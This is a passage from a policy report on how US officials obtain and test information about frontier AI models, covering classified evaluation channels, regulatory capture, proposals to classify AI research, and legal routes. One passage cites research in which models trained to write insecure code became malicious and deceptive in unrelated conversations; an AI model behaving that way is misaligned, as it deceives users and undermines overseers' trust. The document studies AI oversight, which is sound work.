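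Both companies stood to gain from their proposals, but Anthropic's request for government experts and classified computers is hard to explain as simple self-interest, because it would have helped officials check Anthropic's claims. When the Action Plan appeared in July 2025, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its March submission.

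### Conditions for the argument to succeed

Officials need access to the model itself, because in a demonstration the company picks the questions and can rehearse the answers. With direct access, officials can ask their own questions thousands of times and see what the model does with its safeguards switched off.

Governments also need their own experts and computers. If the developer's engineers must run the test and interpret the results, officials still rely on the company's account, even in a classified setting. Egan and colleagues put CAISI's funding at $10 million to $20 million in fiscal year 2025, compared with $88 million planned for its British counterpart the following year. They recommended $59.2 million a year for CAISI, while the Institute for Progress, another think tank, has called for at least $84 million. These figures cover only the civilian office. The NSA's budget is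 secret, so outsiders cannot tell how well equipped the agency is for the larger role it received in 2026.

The results also have to be able to change a decision. Officials can act on a worrying result even if they have no power to stop a release. Egan and colleagues point out that many useful responses lie outside AI, such as better protecting power grids or expanding defenses against biological attack, and that these take time. Once a frontier model has a dangerous ability, cheaper models and models that anyone can download usually acquire it soon after. An early test therefore gives officials advance notice, provided the findings reach someone with the money and authority to act on them.

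Finally, officials need more than one source. They can compare a developer's account with intelligence, other developers' accounts, and reports from employees and outside researchers. Egan and colleagues want stronger protection for whistleblowers. CSET wants that too, along with legal protection for outside researchers who test models. Mingyan Liu proposes having federally funded research centers check the NSA's assessments, which would give officials another source. CSET also warns that too much government secrecy could breed mistrust abroad and keep the public from responding to dangers.

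### Who chooses what officials see

A company can share a great deal of information through a classified channel and still decide what to leave out. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls one version of this problem the "undisclosed-models loophole". After the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5, the company's foreign employees could still have used a stronger internal model that officials knew little about. The institute calls this hypothetical model "Mythos 5.5", but it also cites reports that a real successor finished training in late June 2026 and faced no such controls. The June 2026 order leaves a similar gap, because developers decide whether to bring an unreleased model to the government.

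More companies now take part than in November 2025, when Egan and colleagues called engagement uneven. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Wider participation lets officials compare companies, but it gives them no information about a model that a company keeps to itself.

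Supporters can reply that companies also choose what to publish, so officials lose nothing by adding a private channel. In a meeting, officials can ask follow-up questions and compare the answers with intelligence, and a company that expects such checks has more reason to be accurate. Officials would then know more, but they would not necessarily depend less on the company. An official who has heard a hundred confidential briefings from one developer is better informed than someone who reads its press releases, but without any other source, the official can't check the last briefing any more easily than the first. Dependence falls only when officials receive information that the company did not select, such as the results of their own tests or a report from an employee.

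A legal duty to disclose would be a stronger answer, but supporters of the channels disagree about it. Egan and colleagues want officials to plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case the voluntary arrangements fail. Anthropic accepted in principle that developers might have to test their models, while OpenAI wanted participation to remain optional. If participation does remain optional, the argument depends on companies continuing to find candor worthwhile, and Egan and colleagues expect companies to have more to lose from candor as models become more capable.

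## The case that classified channels create a closed relationship

Critics of the channels mostly accept that officials know too little about frontier models, but they doubt that secret contact with developers is a good way to learn more. Officials who hear mainly from a few companies may come to think as those companies do, and if the conversations are classified, hardly anyone else can notice. The critics range from civil liberties groups to scholars of government secrecy, and some object to only part of the arrangement.

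### How secrecy could help companies capture an agency

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. This can happen without bribery. An agency that gets its facts from an industry tends to see problems as the industry describes them, and staff who came from the industry, or hope to work there, may be reluctant to antagonize it.

The usual defenses against capture depend on public records. Merve Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the agencies that approve drugs, cars and environmental permits use some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can later examine. A rival drugmaker can use those records to show that officials relied on a weak trial. In a classified process, the rival never sees the evidence, and an official who thinks the decision was wrong cannot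 tell a journalist why without risking prosecution.

The AI companies that the government scrutinizes are also its main source of information and its suppliers. Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that the NSA was already testing Anthropic's Mythos in May 2026, and the 2026 memorandum directs agencies to adopt the most advanced models. An agency that uses a model has a reason to hope that tests of it find nothing wrong.

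Agencies also depend on the industry for people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that expertise in testing frontier models is increasingly concentrated in private companies, so an agency that wants good testers may have to hire them from the firms they will test. At the White House, David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. Horizon notes that the council's members include the investor Marc Andreessen and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

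The drafting of the June 2026 order shows how much influence companies can have in private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave officials feedback and "red lines" on the wording, in meetings where a government lawyer asked industry representatives to sign nondisclosure agreements, according to an unnamed source quoted by TechCentral.ie. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces Trump's rejection of the May draft to a phone call that morning, in which Sacks reportedly passed on industry worries. The public knows this because someone leaked the draft and officials talked to reporters. If the draft had been classified, leaking it could have been a crime.

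But a captured government would be unlikely to treat a leading company the way the US government has treated Anthropic. In February 2026 the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense and security institute RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel uses the word "capture" for nearly the opposite danger, that without shared standards each developer negotiates with Washington alone and officials can shape what it sells.

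Both dangers could exist at once, since a company the government favors may influence the rules while one it disfavors gives in to pressure. Outsiders who see only the final decision cannot easily tell which happened.

### Claims that nobody outside can correct

The head of a developer might tell cleared officials, in a secure room, that the company will automate most of its own research within a year and that a Chinese rival is close behind. The officials might respond by buying more of the company's models or restricting its competitors. The executive may be sincere, but an academic who would find the evidence weak won't know about the claim, and a competitor that tried the same methods and failed will have no chance to say so.

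Supporters of the channels also worry that developers may exaggerate what their models can do, and want officials to test the models themselves. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, called for such testing in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), citing developers' "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". Critics add that officials who test in secret can also make mistakes, and need someone outside to catch them.

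Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, which people with different missions and ambitions help to correct. She writes mainly about agencies that use AI in secret work, where an opaque system operates inside an already opaque institution. The same reasoning applies to officials who judge a developer's claims.

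Although Deeks sees companies as part of the problem, she hopes that technology firms might restrain the agencies, because the agencies need their expertise and infrastructure. Faiza Patel, who co-directs the national security program at the Brennan Center, a civil liberties and law institute, thinks this is unlikely. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), she points out that AI companies have pushed hard for agencies to adopt their products and often warn against regulation.

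The restriction on Anthropic's models suggests what outside criticism can add. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department apparently imposed the restriction because another company had warned it of a loophole in the models' safeguards. Anthropic and the government disagreed about the flaw. Because the restriction was public, technology and security executives could sign a letter asking officials to lift it and to assess such risks openly in future. If the warning and the response had both been classified, the executives would not have known about the restriction and could not have objected to it.

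### Rules that companies outside the channel cannot read

Hickok argues that smaller AI companies, academics and journalists cannot learn what qualifies a model as a covered frontier model, how officials chose the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. A start-up therefore cannot plan for a review or tell whether officials treated a larger rival more leniently. The White House has reportedly excluded open-weight models, but their developers cannot check the terms of the exclusion while the framework remains secret.

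Secrecy also covers who gets early access to restricted models. Michelle De Mooy reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that about 100 organizations had early access by August 2026, and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the power to help choose these organizations as a way to pick winners and losers, since those left out may be less prepared for new kinds of attack. Hurel's RUSI commentary adds that early-access status with the government can itself help a developer win contracts. Large developers may therefore have a commercial reason to accept a secret scheme that they would oppose if it applied equally to everyone.

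The privacy group EPIC makes a narrower complaint in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It objects that Trump discarded a framework, issued alongside the 2024 memorandum, that banned some government uses of AI and required extra scrutiny of others. It does not object to the channels themselves. The 2026 memorandum promises only that agencies will respect the law and civil liberties, so the public has fewer written rules for judging what agencies do with the models they acquire.

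### What the critics would publish

Few critics want everything published. De Mooy accepts that the government may review powerful models before release and that some technical detail should stay classified. She wants officials to publish which capabilities trigger a review, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether its model will need one. There is a precedent in export controls, which for decades have used public thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor speed, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, likewise sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model.

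Hurel contrasts the June 2026 order with the European Union's AI Act, which publicly sets out the EU AI Office's powers to demand information from developers, evaluate their models and bring in independent experts. Hurel acknowledges, though, that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator.

Other proposals concern who checks the officials. Mingyan Liu's paper for the Federation of American Scientists, which proposed outside review of the NSA's assessments, also recommends that the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, publish criteria for "trusted partners" based on what an organization does. The Brennan Center notes that Congress could create and fund an independent testing authority.

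Patel recommends unclassified summaries and cites the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance as an example. Congress required officials to review the court's important opinions for release. The public has since learned from the redacted versions how some surveillance programs work and whether agencies followed the rules. She infers that agencies could say more about their use of AI than people commonly assume.

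### CAISI or the NSA as lead tester

OpenAI sided with the critics on who should lead the testing. In 2025 it had wanted participation to be voluntary. On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that Congress make CAISI a permanent agency. Once CAISI had enough experts, Congress would require the most capable models to undergo its evaluation before public release. OpenAI argued that elected governments should set the rules for frontier AI and need a trusted institution to give them independent technical advice. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's Chris Lehane also told Politico the order's benchmarking plan could cause confusion about how closely the NSA would scrutinize models.

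In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter article *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball wrote that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would keep the process from becoming a licensing system, whereas a classified process could become one in practice. Companies cannot easily resist a demand when they cannot see its legal and technical basis. Mowshowitz, who wants stronger safety rules than OpenAI proposed, agreed that power should not concentrate in the NSA.

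| | June 2026 order | OpenAI | De Mooy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The NSA's director makes the determination | CAISI | No particular agency |
| What triggers review | A classified threshold | A narrow requirement for the most capable models | Published categories of ability and a standard of evidence |
| If time runs out | Not stated | The developer may release the model | Release, unless officials invoke a legal power |
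| If the developer disagrees | No appeal stated | CAISI can recommend changes but not block release | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
| What the public learns | No reporting required | The developer publishes the findings and its response | Yearly statistics and prompt notice of restrictions |

OpenAI's plan would serve the company's interests by overriding state laws on the same risks and denying CAISI the power to stop a release. It would also have the developer publish the findings, so the public would still depend on a company's account unless CAISI published its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup* points out that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to finish on time.

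CAISI is poorly placed to keep up. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in November, found that the center had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and had far less money than its British counterpart. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people thought this might bring the center more money and prominence, while others feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry. A civilian agency can therefore publish as little as an intelligence agency and be just as exposed to political pressure. The stronger version of the critics' proposal is a civilian tester with a legal duty to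 publish and enough money to do the work, which only Congress can provide.

The NSA has the expertise but also wants to use the models. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told a conference in May 2026 that it would be "insane" to deny the agency early access to the most capable hacking tools, Defense One reported. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. His argument for access is sensible, but he treats the NSA as a user of the models, and critics worry about that overlap of roles.

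### Why supporters want to keep the tests secret

Supporters of the channels reply that if the government published its hacking benchmark, a foreign intelligence service could see which kinds of attack American officials know how to detect and work on the others. Hickok concedes this. Developers could also keep their models just below a published threshold. De Mooy acknowledges that they can do this when the threshold is a limit on computing power, and would treat any threshold as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

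Supporters also argue that unclassified tests cannot measure the worst dangers, because only people who know weapons secrets can judge some of a model's answers. DualChem, a test of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses, shows how much unclassified testing can do. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests for public and private customers, developed it with CAISI and announced it in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

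Scale withholds the DualChem questions because models can learn the answers to widely distributed tests. It still reported results for about 30 models, so testers can keep questions from the models without classifying the whole exercise. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67 percent correctly. Even when models recognized a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it. But DualChem measures knowledge and caution across a broad field, and a good score does not show that a model could guide someone through building a working weapon.

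Vinh Nguyen makes a more general case for the channels in Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, a pair of Council on Foreign Relations commentaries. He expects honest exchange to correct the blind spots of both officials and developers, provided they treat access as real collaboration. The problem for the critics is that nobody outside the exchange could tell whether it was honest.

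Frazier and Rozenshtein accept much of the criticism but still favor a classified process. They think the threat from AI-assisted hacking justifies the drawbacks of an opaque benchmark. Without a formal process, they argue, agencies would still get access through back channels, on terms that vary from case to case. This is a good reason to have a written procedure but a weaker reason to keep it secret, since officials could publish the deadlines, the grounds for review and the outcomes while withholding the test questions.

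## Proposals to make frontier AI research a state secret

Some writers expect frontier models to become decisive weapons, and want the government to guard the methods for building them as it guards warhead designs. They reject the assumption, common among both supporters and critics of the classified channels, that private companies will keep doing the research and deciding who may read it. Under their proposals, researchers would hold clearances and work in secure rooms. Officials would rarely need a company's account of a model, because they would be running the project or working inside it. Journalists, academics and most foreign governments would know far less than they do now.

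### Aschenbrenner's case for secure rooms

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. He thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does intellectual work at least as well as people, by about 2027. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to follow soon after.

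In *Lock Down the Labs*, the essay on security, he says a spy would want to steal both a model's weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the ideas that let a developer train a better model with the same chips. He considered the weights of 2024 to be of minor value, because a thief without the algorithmic secrets would get only one model, while the ideas are useful in every later training run. He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude (roughly a factor of three) a year, or a factor of 100 over four years. Keeping such ideas secret could therefore be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times the computing power. By comparison, he thought American export controls on chips might triple computing costs for Chinese developers.

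Aschenbrenner then argued that companies cannot keep these secrets from a determined state. He wrote that thousands of people at the leading developers had access to the most important ones, with almost no background checks. Prosecutors had charged a Google engineer with stealing AI files by pasting them into a notes application and converting the notes to PDFs, which escaped immediate detection. Better habits would stop ordinary thieves, and Aschenbrenner pointed to trading firms that protect ideas a rival could grasp in an hour's conversation, but foreign intelligence services are harder to stop. He cited a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights of an AGI model even after an all-out private effort to protect them, if the theft were its top priority. Only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below ten percent.

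He concluded that all research staff should eventually hold clearances, work in secure rooms, be monitored constantly and have less freedom to leave. The data centers would have no connection to outside networks, and the NSA would regularly try to break in. He argued that only the government can vet people so intrusively and threaten leakers with prison. He wanted the work to start at once because he expected the key ideas to leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

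That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders cannot tell whether Aschenbrenner was right. Chinese developers release strong models, but they could have built them with stolen ideas, by distillation or by making the same discoveries themselves. The expert behind the estimate is unnamed. Aschenbrenner also has money at stake. Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* that his essays became the investment thesis of a $1.5 billion hedge fund.

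His evidence supports strict security more clearly than it supports classification. A company can build a secure room, separate its projects and watch its staff without making anything a state secret, and the Google engineer faced criminal charges over company files that were not classified. Classification would also give the government power over the company itself, which could no longer publish its discoveries or choose who saw them.

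### Joint projects with cleared staff

In another essay, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. It might nationalize the developers, but he thinks a joint venture between the government, the developers and the cloud companies is more likely, under contracts like those the Pentagon has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for much of the computing. Companies could sell civilian applications once the most dangerous period had passed, just as Boeing used its bomber technology for the 707 airliner.

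Security is only one of his reasons. He also thinks no chief executive should command a weapon this powerful, and that elected governments have long experience of controlling armies. He presents a government project mainly as a prediction, and admits he is not confident it would handle the safety problems competently. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questioned the assumptions behind his dates. So far the US government has left the research with the companies.

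In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together with companies, at sites with extensive security controls. A pilot project would come first, and the remaining private projects would join later. Access to advanced chips would be the incentive to take part. Belfield argues that such a project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a few companies or a single state. But it would need foreign staff, whom American clearance rules mostly exclude.

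A secure site can still contain compromised equipment. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that building a national project from today's components could give China hidden ways to spy on or sabotage the project's data centers. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and the paper says that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years.

Another objection is that the government does not need to keep the models themselves secret. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, argues that a general model is of limited use for secret work until someone adds the data and context of that work, which agencies already know how to protect. This is a good answer to the claim that agencies need exclusive models, but a weaker one to the fear of theft, because a foreign intelligence service could add its own secret files to a stolen model.

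### The meetings that Andreessen and Horowitz described

The best-known claim that US officials considered classifying AI comes from two opponents of the idea, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. On the podcast *Honestly* in December 2024, Andreessen described meetings with Biden administration officials. According to a summary by MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy outlet, he said that the government planned to limit AI to a handful of big companies under its control, and that his team had been warned against funding start-ups.

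In a January 2025 interview excerpted by Mind Matters, he also described officials being asked how they could possibly control AI. They answered, "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War", and said they would do the same for mathematics or AI if necessary. In AWG's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), Horowitz recalls objecting that restricting models would mean outlawing mathematics. He says an official replied, "Yes, we can do that", and mentioned nuclear physics in the 1940s. Both accounts include the comparison with physics, but the wording differs and neither names the official.

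Public responses have dealt mainly with the claim about start-ups. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of the alleged plan to favor a few companies, "I don't think it's true". He had attended meetings with the administration and heard nothing like it, though OpenAI would probably have been one of the favored companies. Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming* reports that Ben Buchanan, Biden's former adviser on AI, avoided a yes or no when an interviewer put the claim to him. Neither response, as reported, denies the remark about classification. David Sacks called Andreessen's account true in March 2026, but he had not served in the Biden administration.

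Even if both investors remember correctly, the official was describing something the government could do. Neither investor quotes an order or a plan to do it, and the public text of the 2024 memorandum contains no such plan. The official's account of history was also imprecise, since Congress made weapons design and the production of bomb material secret but basic physics stayed in textbooks.

### Laws that might reach a private training method

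Executive Order 13526 does not reach a training method that a developer discovers at its own expense. Several other laws go further.

The broadest secrecy rule is in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the category of Restricted Data. This category covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, whoever creates it, without an official having to decide. The rule covers private and even academic work, as Mark and Scher note in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), the most detailed legal analysis of classifying AI research.

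An AI training method falls outside Restricted Data, however dangerous it is, because it does not concern nuclear weapons or material. But if a model worked out a correct detail of warhead design during a test, the wording of the Atomic Energy Act would seem to cover the transcript, even if nobody at the company held a clearance.

Congress could create a similar category for AI, and Mark and Scher argue that only Congress could. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher considered using the Defense Production Act instead of new legislation and found it a poor fit. The Act lets a president put defense orders first, prevent hoarding and demand information. These powers help the government secure supplies,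 but they do not let the president forbid a company to publish.

A new law would be hard to draft. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 could define restricted data by naming weapons and a few physical materials, but a definition for AI would have to separate dangerous training methods from the statistics and software engineering that ordinary companies and universities use every day. Under a broad definition, graduate students could commit crimes by accident, while a narrow one might not cover the next discovery.

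The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventions, but only through patent applications. If a defense agency concludes that publishing an application would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year, agencies can renew it, and the inventor can seek compensation. Roughly 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s. A developer that treats its method as a trade secret never files an application, so officials could not issue a secrecy order for that method under the Act.

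Export controls apply when technology leaves the country and when someone shows it to a foreign national inside the United States. The government could require a license before a developer explained its method to a French engineer in California, much as the June 2026 directive kept foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models. It could not use these controls to stop two American engineers from discussing the method. The main commercial export rules also generally exempt published information, and in the 1990s judges treated a license requirement for an encryption program as a restraint on speech.

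Contracts can impose the broadest secrecy, provided the developer signs. If the government funds the research, it can classify the results and demand the right to review papers before publication. Courts are more willing to enforce secrecy that people have agreed to. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writings for review. But a developer with enough private money can refuse the terms. Officials can also simply ask developers to pause research, as the NSA reportedly did in 2026 with their work on cryptography.

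Here is what each route could do about the method:

| Route | Telling an American colleague | Telling a foreign colleague | Publishing the method | Another US company finds it independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Secrecy order | Can forbid | Can forbid | Can forbid | Covered only if that company also seeks a patent |
| Export controls | Not covered | Can require a license | Doubtful | Same limits apply to that company |
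| Government contract | Can forbid | Can forbid | Can forbid | Not covered |
| New "born secret" law for AI | Could forbid | Could forbid | Could forbid if courts agreed | Could cover it |

### United States v. Progressive and the First Amendment

Only one court has directly considered whether the government can enforce the "born secret" rule against a publisher. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication. The judge agreed, reasoning that such destructive information could threaten people's lives and therefore their freedom to speak.

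Within months, another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on it, so the decision does not bind other courts.

The judge's order was a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it takes place. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop *The New York Times* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Under the test from that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A classification stamp does not meet the test by itself, so the government has to go to court and persuade a judge.

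Mark and Scher expect a ban on publishing AI research to face this test. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but probably not weights, which people use to instruct a machine rather than to express ideas to each other. They expect commercial research to get some protection too, though perhaps less than academic research. The distinction between algorithms and weights is awkward for Aschenbrenner's proposal, because he most urgently wants to keep algorithmic ideas secret, and those probably have the stronger protection.

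In 1979, the government could show the judge what a hydrogen bomb does. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos found now give the government better evidence. But it would still have to show that publishing one training method would surely cause immediate damage, even though a reader would first have to train a model with it and then misuse the model.

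Restrictions on releasing models have a better chance in court. Mark and Scher compare them to other licensing schemes, which judges accept if the standards are clear, decisions are quick, a court can review them and the government has to justify a refusal. They also point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to teach peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher's doubts about the legality of classifying research carry some weight because both consider it a sound policy, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

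The constitutional limits matter only when someone wants to publish. The leading developers have largely stopped publishing their best methods, and a developer that agreed to keep a method secret would have no reason to sue. A classification law would therefore meet the most resistance from academics and from developers who release their models openly.

### Theft and rediscovery

Aschenbrenner's favorite precedent is from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard and others persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could slow neutrons in a nuclear reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite incorrectly, and the German project turned to heavy water, which it could not get in sufficient quantity. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the German bomb. Arvin Quist, in a history of classification that Mark and Scher quote, writes more cautiously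 that the German program might have gone very differently. The scientists also kept the secret voluntarily and needed to keep it for only a few years.

Horowitz draws the opposite lesson from the years that followed, when Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design despite American classification and the Soviet Union built its own bomb. Proponents can reply that even imperfect secrecy delays rivals, and that their goal is to keep the lead.

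Physical constraints also reinforced nuclear secrecy, since someone who knew how a bomb worked still needed plutonium or enriched uranium. Someone who learns a training method can test it on a small model, using equipment that is far easier to obtain. Belfield points out, though, that the most capable models need enormous data centers, and that many steps of the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. The dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. If he is right, governments would do better to control chips than ideas. His scheme would be much less effective if better algorithms let developers use far fewer chips, and Aschenbrenner expects improvements of roughly that size.

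Models that anyone can download are a further difficulty, because a secrecy law cannot recall weights from computers around the world, and researchers abroad can study those models and the papers that describe them. Aschenbrenner accepts that the basic methods are public but wants to protect the next breakthroughs, which he expected developers to make in private. Secrecy could protect an idea that nobody else expects, but it would do little for one that several teams can reach from the same published work.

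### Slower research and fewer outside checks

Aschenbrenner concedes that strict security slows research, but argues that a country is better off working at 90 percent of its former speed with its secrets safe than at full speed while a rival steals everything. He adds that no developer will accept the delay alone, because its competitors would overtake it, and that an abrupt crackdown later would delay research more than gradual preparation would.

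Whether secrecy widens the American lead depends on how fast the rival moves without stolen ideas. Suppose American developers would make 12 months' worth of progress in a year without strict security, and a rival who steals everything keeps pace with them. Secrecy slows the Americans by 10 percent, to 10.8 months' worth. If the rival manages only 8 on its own, the American lead grows by 2.8 months a year. If it manages 11, the lead shrinks by 0.2 months a year. The 10 percent slowdown is only Aschenbrenner's illustration, and the long wait for clearances could make the first year much slower than that.

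He would limit the damage by giving the key details of each breakthrough only to the dozens of people who need them. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes a similar arrangement for an AI Manhattan Project, with fortified data centers that divide information between laboratories so that few people see the whole. This limits what a single spy can steal, but it also means that an engineer who could have fixed another team's problem may never hear about it.

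Clearance rules would exclude nearly all foreign researchers, including some who helped invent the methods being classified. They would keep that knowledge after leaving. Aschenbrenner himself worries that a Chinese company could hire someone with all the secrets for $100 million, and dismissing foreign staff would give such companies more people to approach. The government could grant exceptions, but it would then have to vet people whose lives and families are largely abroad. Allies could lose access too. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* reports that the June 2026 directive cutting off foreign nationals also cut off the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, one of the leading testers of advanced models.

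Safety research has relied heavily on outsiders who could experiment with models and publish what they found. Mark and Scher cite one such experiment, in which researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that some became malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. Other teams could repeat the experiment and look for the cause. If the training methods of the most capable models were secret, only cleared researchers could study how those methods go wrong, and they could not ask the rest of the field for help.

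Proponents answer that security is a safety measure, because a thief can strip out a model's safeguards and a country with a lead of only a month or two will not dare to pause. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years could give researchers an extra six months to make a superintelligent system safe. He does not explain how outsiders would know that the government had used the time this way.

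## Whether governments can test models for themselves

Supporters of the channels expect testing to free officials from having to take a developer's word for what its models can do. Critics reply that nobody outside can judge a secret test. The record so far gives both sides something. Government weapons scientists have learned things about Anthropic's models that the company could not have told them, and civilian testers have found flaws that it then repaired. But unless a model was already open to the public, officials could usually test only what a developer agreed to provide, and nobody has publicly tied a classified result to a decision about a model's release. (Reports that officials rejected some models in 2026, which a later section covers with the NSA's work on cryptography, may be an exception.)

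### How a classified evaluation works

Specialists in the classified subject, such as nuclear weapons scientists or the NSA's hackers, write the questions. They also need a way to mark the answers and a baseline, such as how far a trained chemist gets without the model. Without the baseline, a high score may only mean that the information was easy to find. Testers call the help that a model adds "uplift".

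Agencies can hire help with unclassified questions. For the DualChem chemistry test, the government chose the field, experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, according to FedScoop.

The testers also need a version of the model that they can safely ask about classified subjects. Most people use frontier models through the developer's servers, and their questions may stay in the company's logs. If a scientist typed in a secret detail of warhead design, company staff without clearances might be able to read it. Secret questions therefore require a model that runs on a classified network, cut off from the public internet. Defense One points out that when NSA officials speak of having "access" to a model, they could mean either arrangement.

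Testers with query access can type questions and read the answers. Testers who hold the weights can also retrain the model on secret files, as a foreign state might after stealing it, and examine its internal activity while it answers. Even then, a test sets only a lower limit on the model's ability, because a model that fails a problem might have solved it with better instructions, more attempts or a connection to other software.

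When a commercial model refuses to discuss bomb design, testers can't tell how much information it could provide. To find out, they need a version without the training and filters that make it refuse. They should also test the normal version, because most attackers would have to get past its safeguards.

A model's answers may be as secret as the test questions. If so, the developer's engineers could not read them without the right clearance and would depend on whatever summary the government gave them. For hacking tests under the June 2026 order, the NSA's director decides when to share an assessment with developers, as Senator Budd noted in his letter to the White House.

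### Why neither side can share everything

A complete test would combine the government's secrets with the company's. Officials can't show their questions to uncleared engineers, because a question alone can reveal a secret. If an examiner asks whether a particular step in a weapon's design would work, a reader learns that the step matters.

Developers guard their model weights, and a copy on a government machine gives thieves another target. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the unclassified research systems around the nuclear laboratories are easier to enter than the weapons networks. A spy looking for commercial AI there might also find information close to the nuclear program, and the US government might mistake the theft for preparation for an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

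Agencies and developers have several partial solutions, each with a cost.

| Solution | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A copy on a classified network | The developer supplies the model and officials ask secret questions there | Thieves have another copy to aim at |
| Substitute questions | Officials write unclassified questions that need similar skills | The substitutes may miss the real danger |
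| Broad indicators | Officials describe warning signs without the secrets behind them | The developer cannot check the reasoning |
| Cleared company staff | A few engineers help with the test in a secure room | They cannot tell most colleagues what they saw |
| An outside assessor | A federally funded research center works with both sides | The review takes longer |

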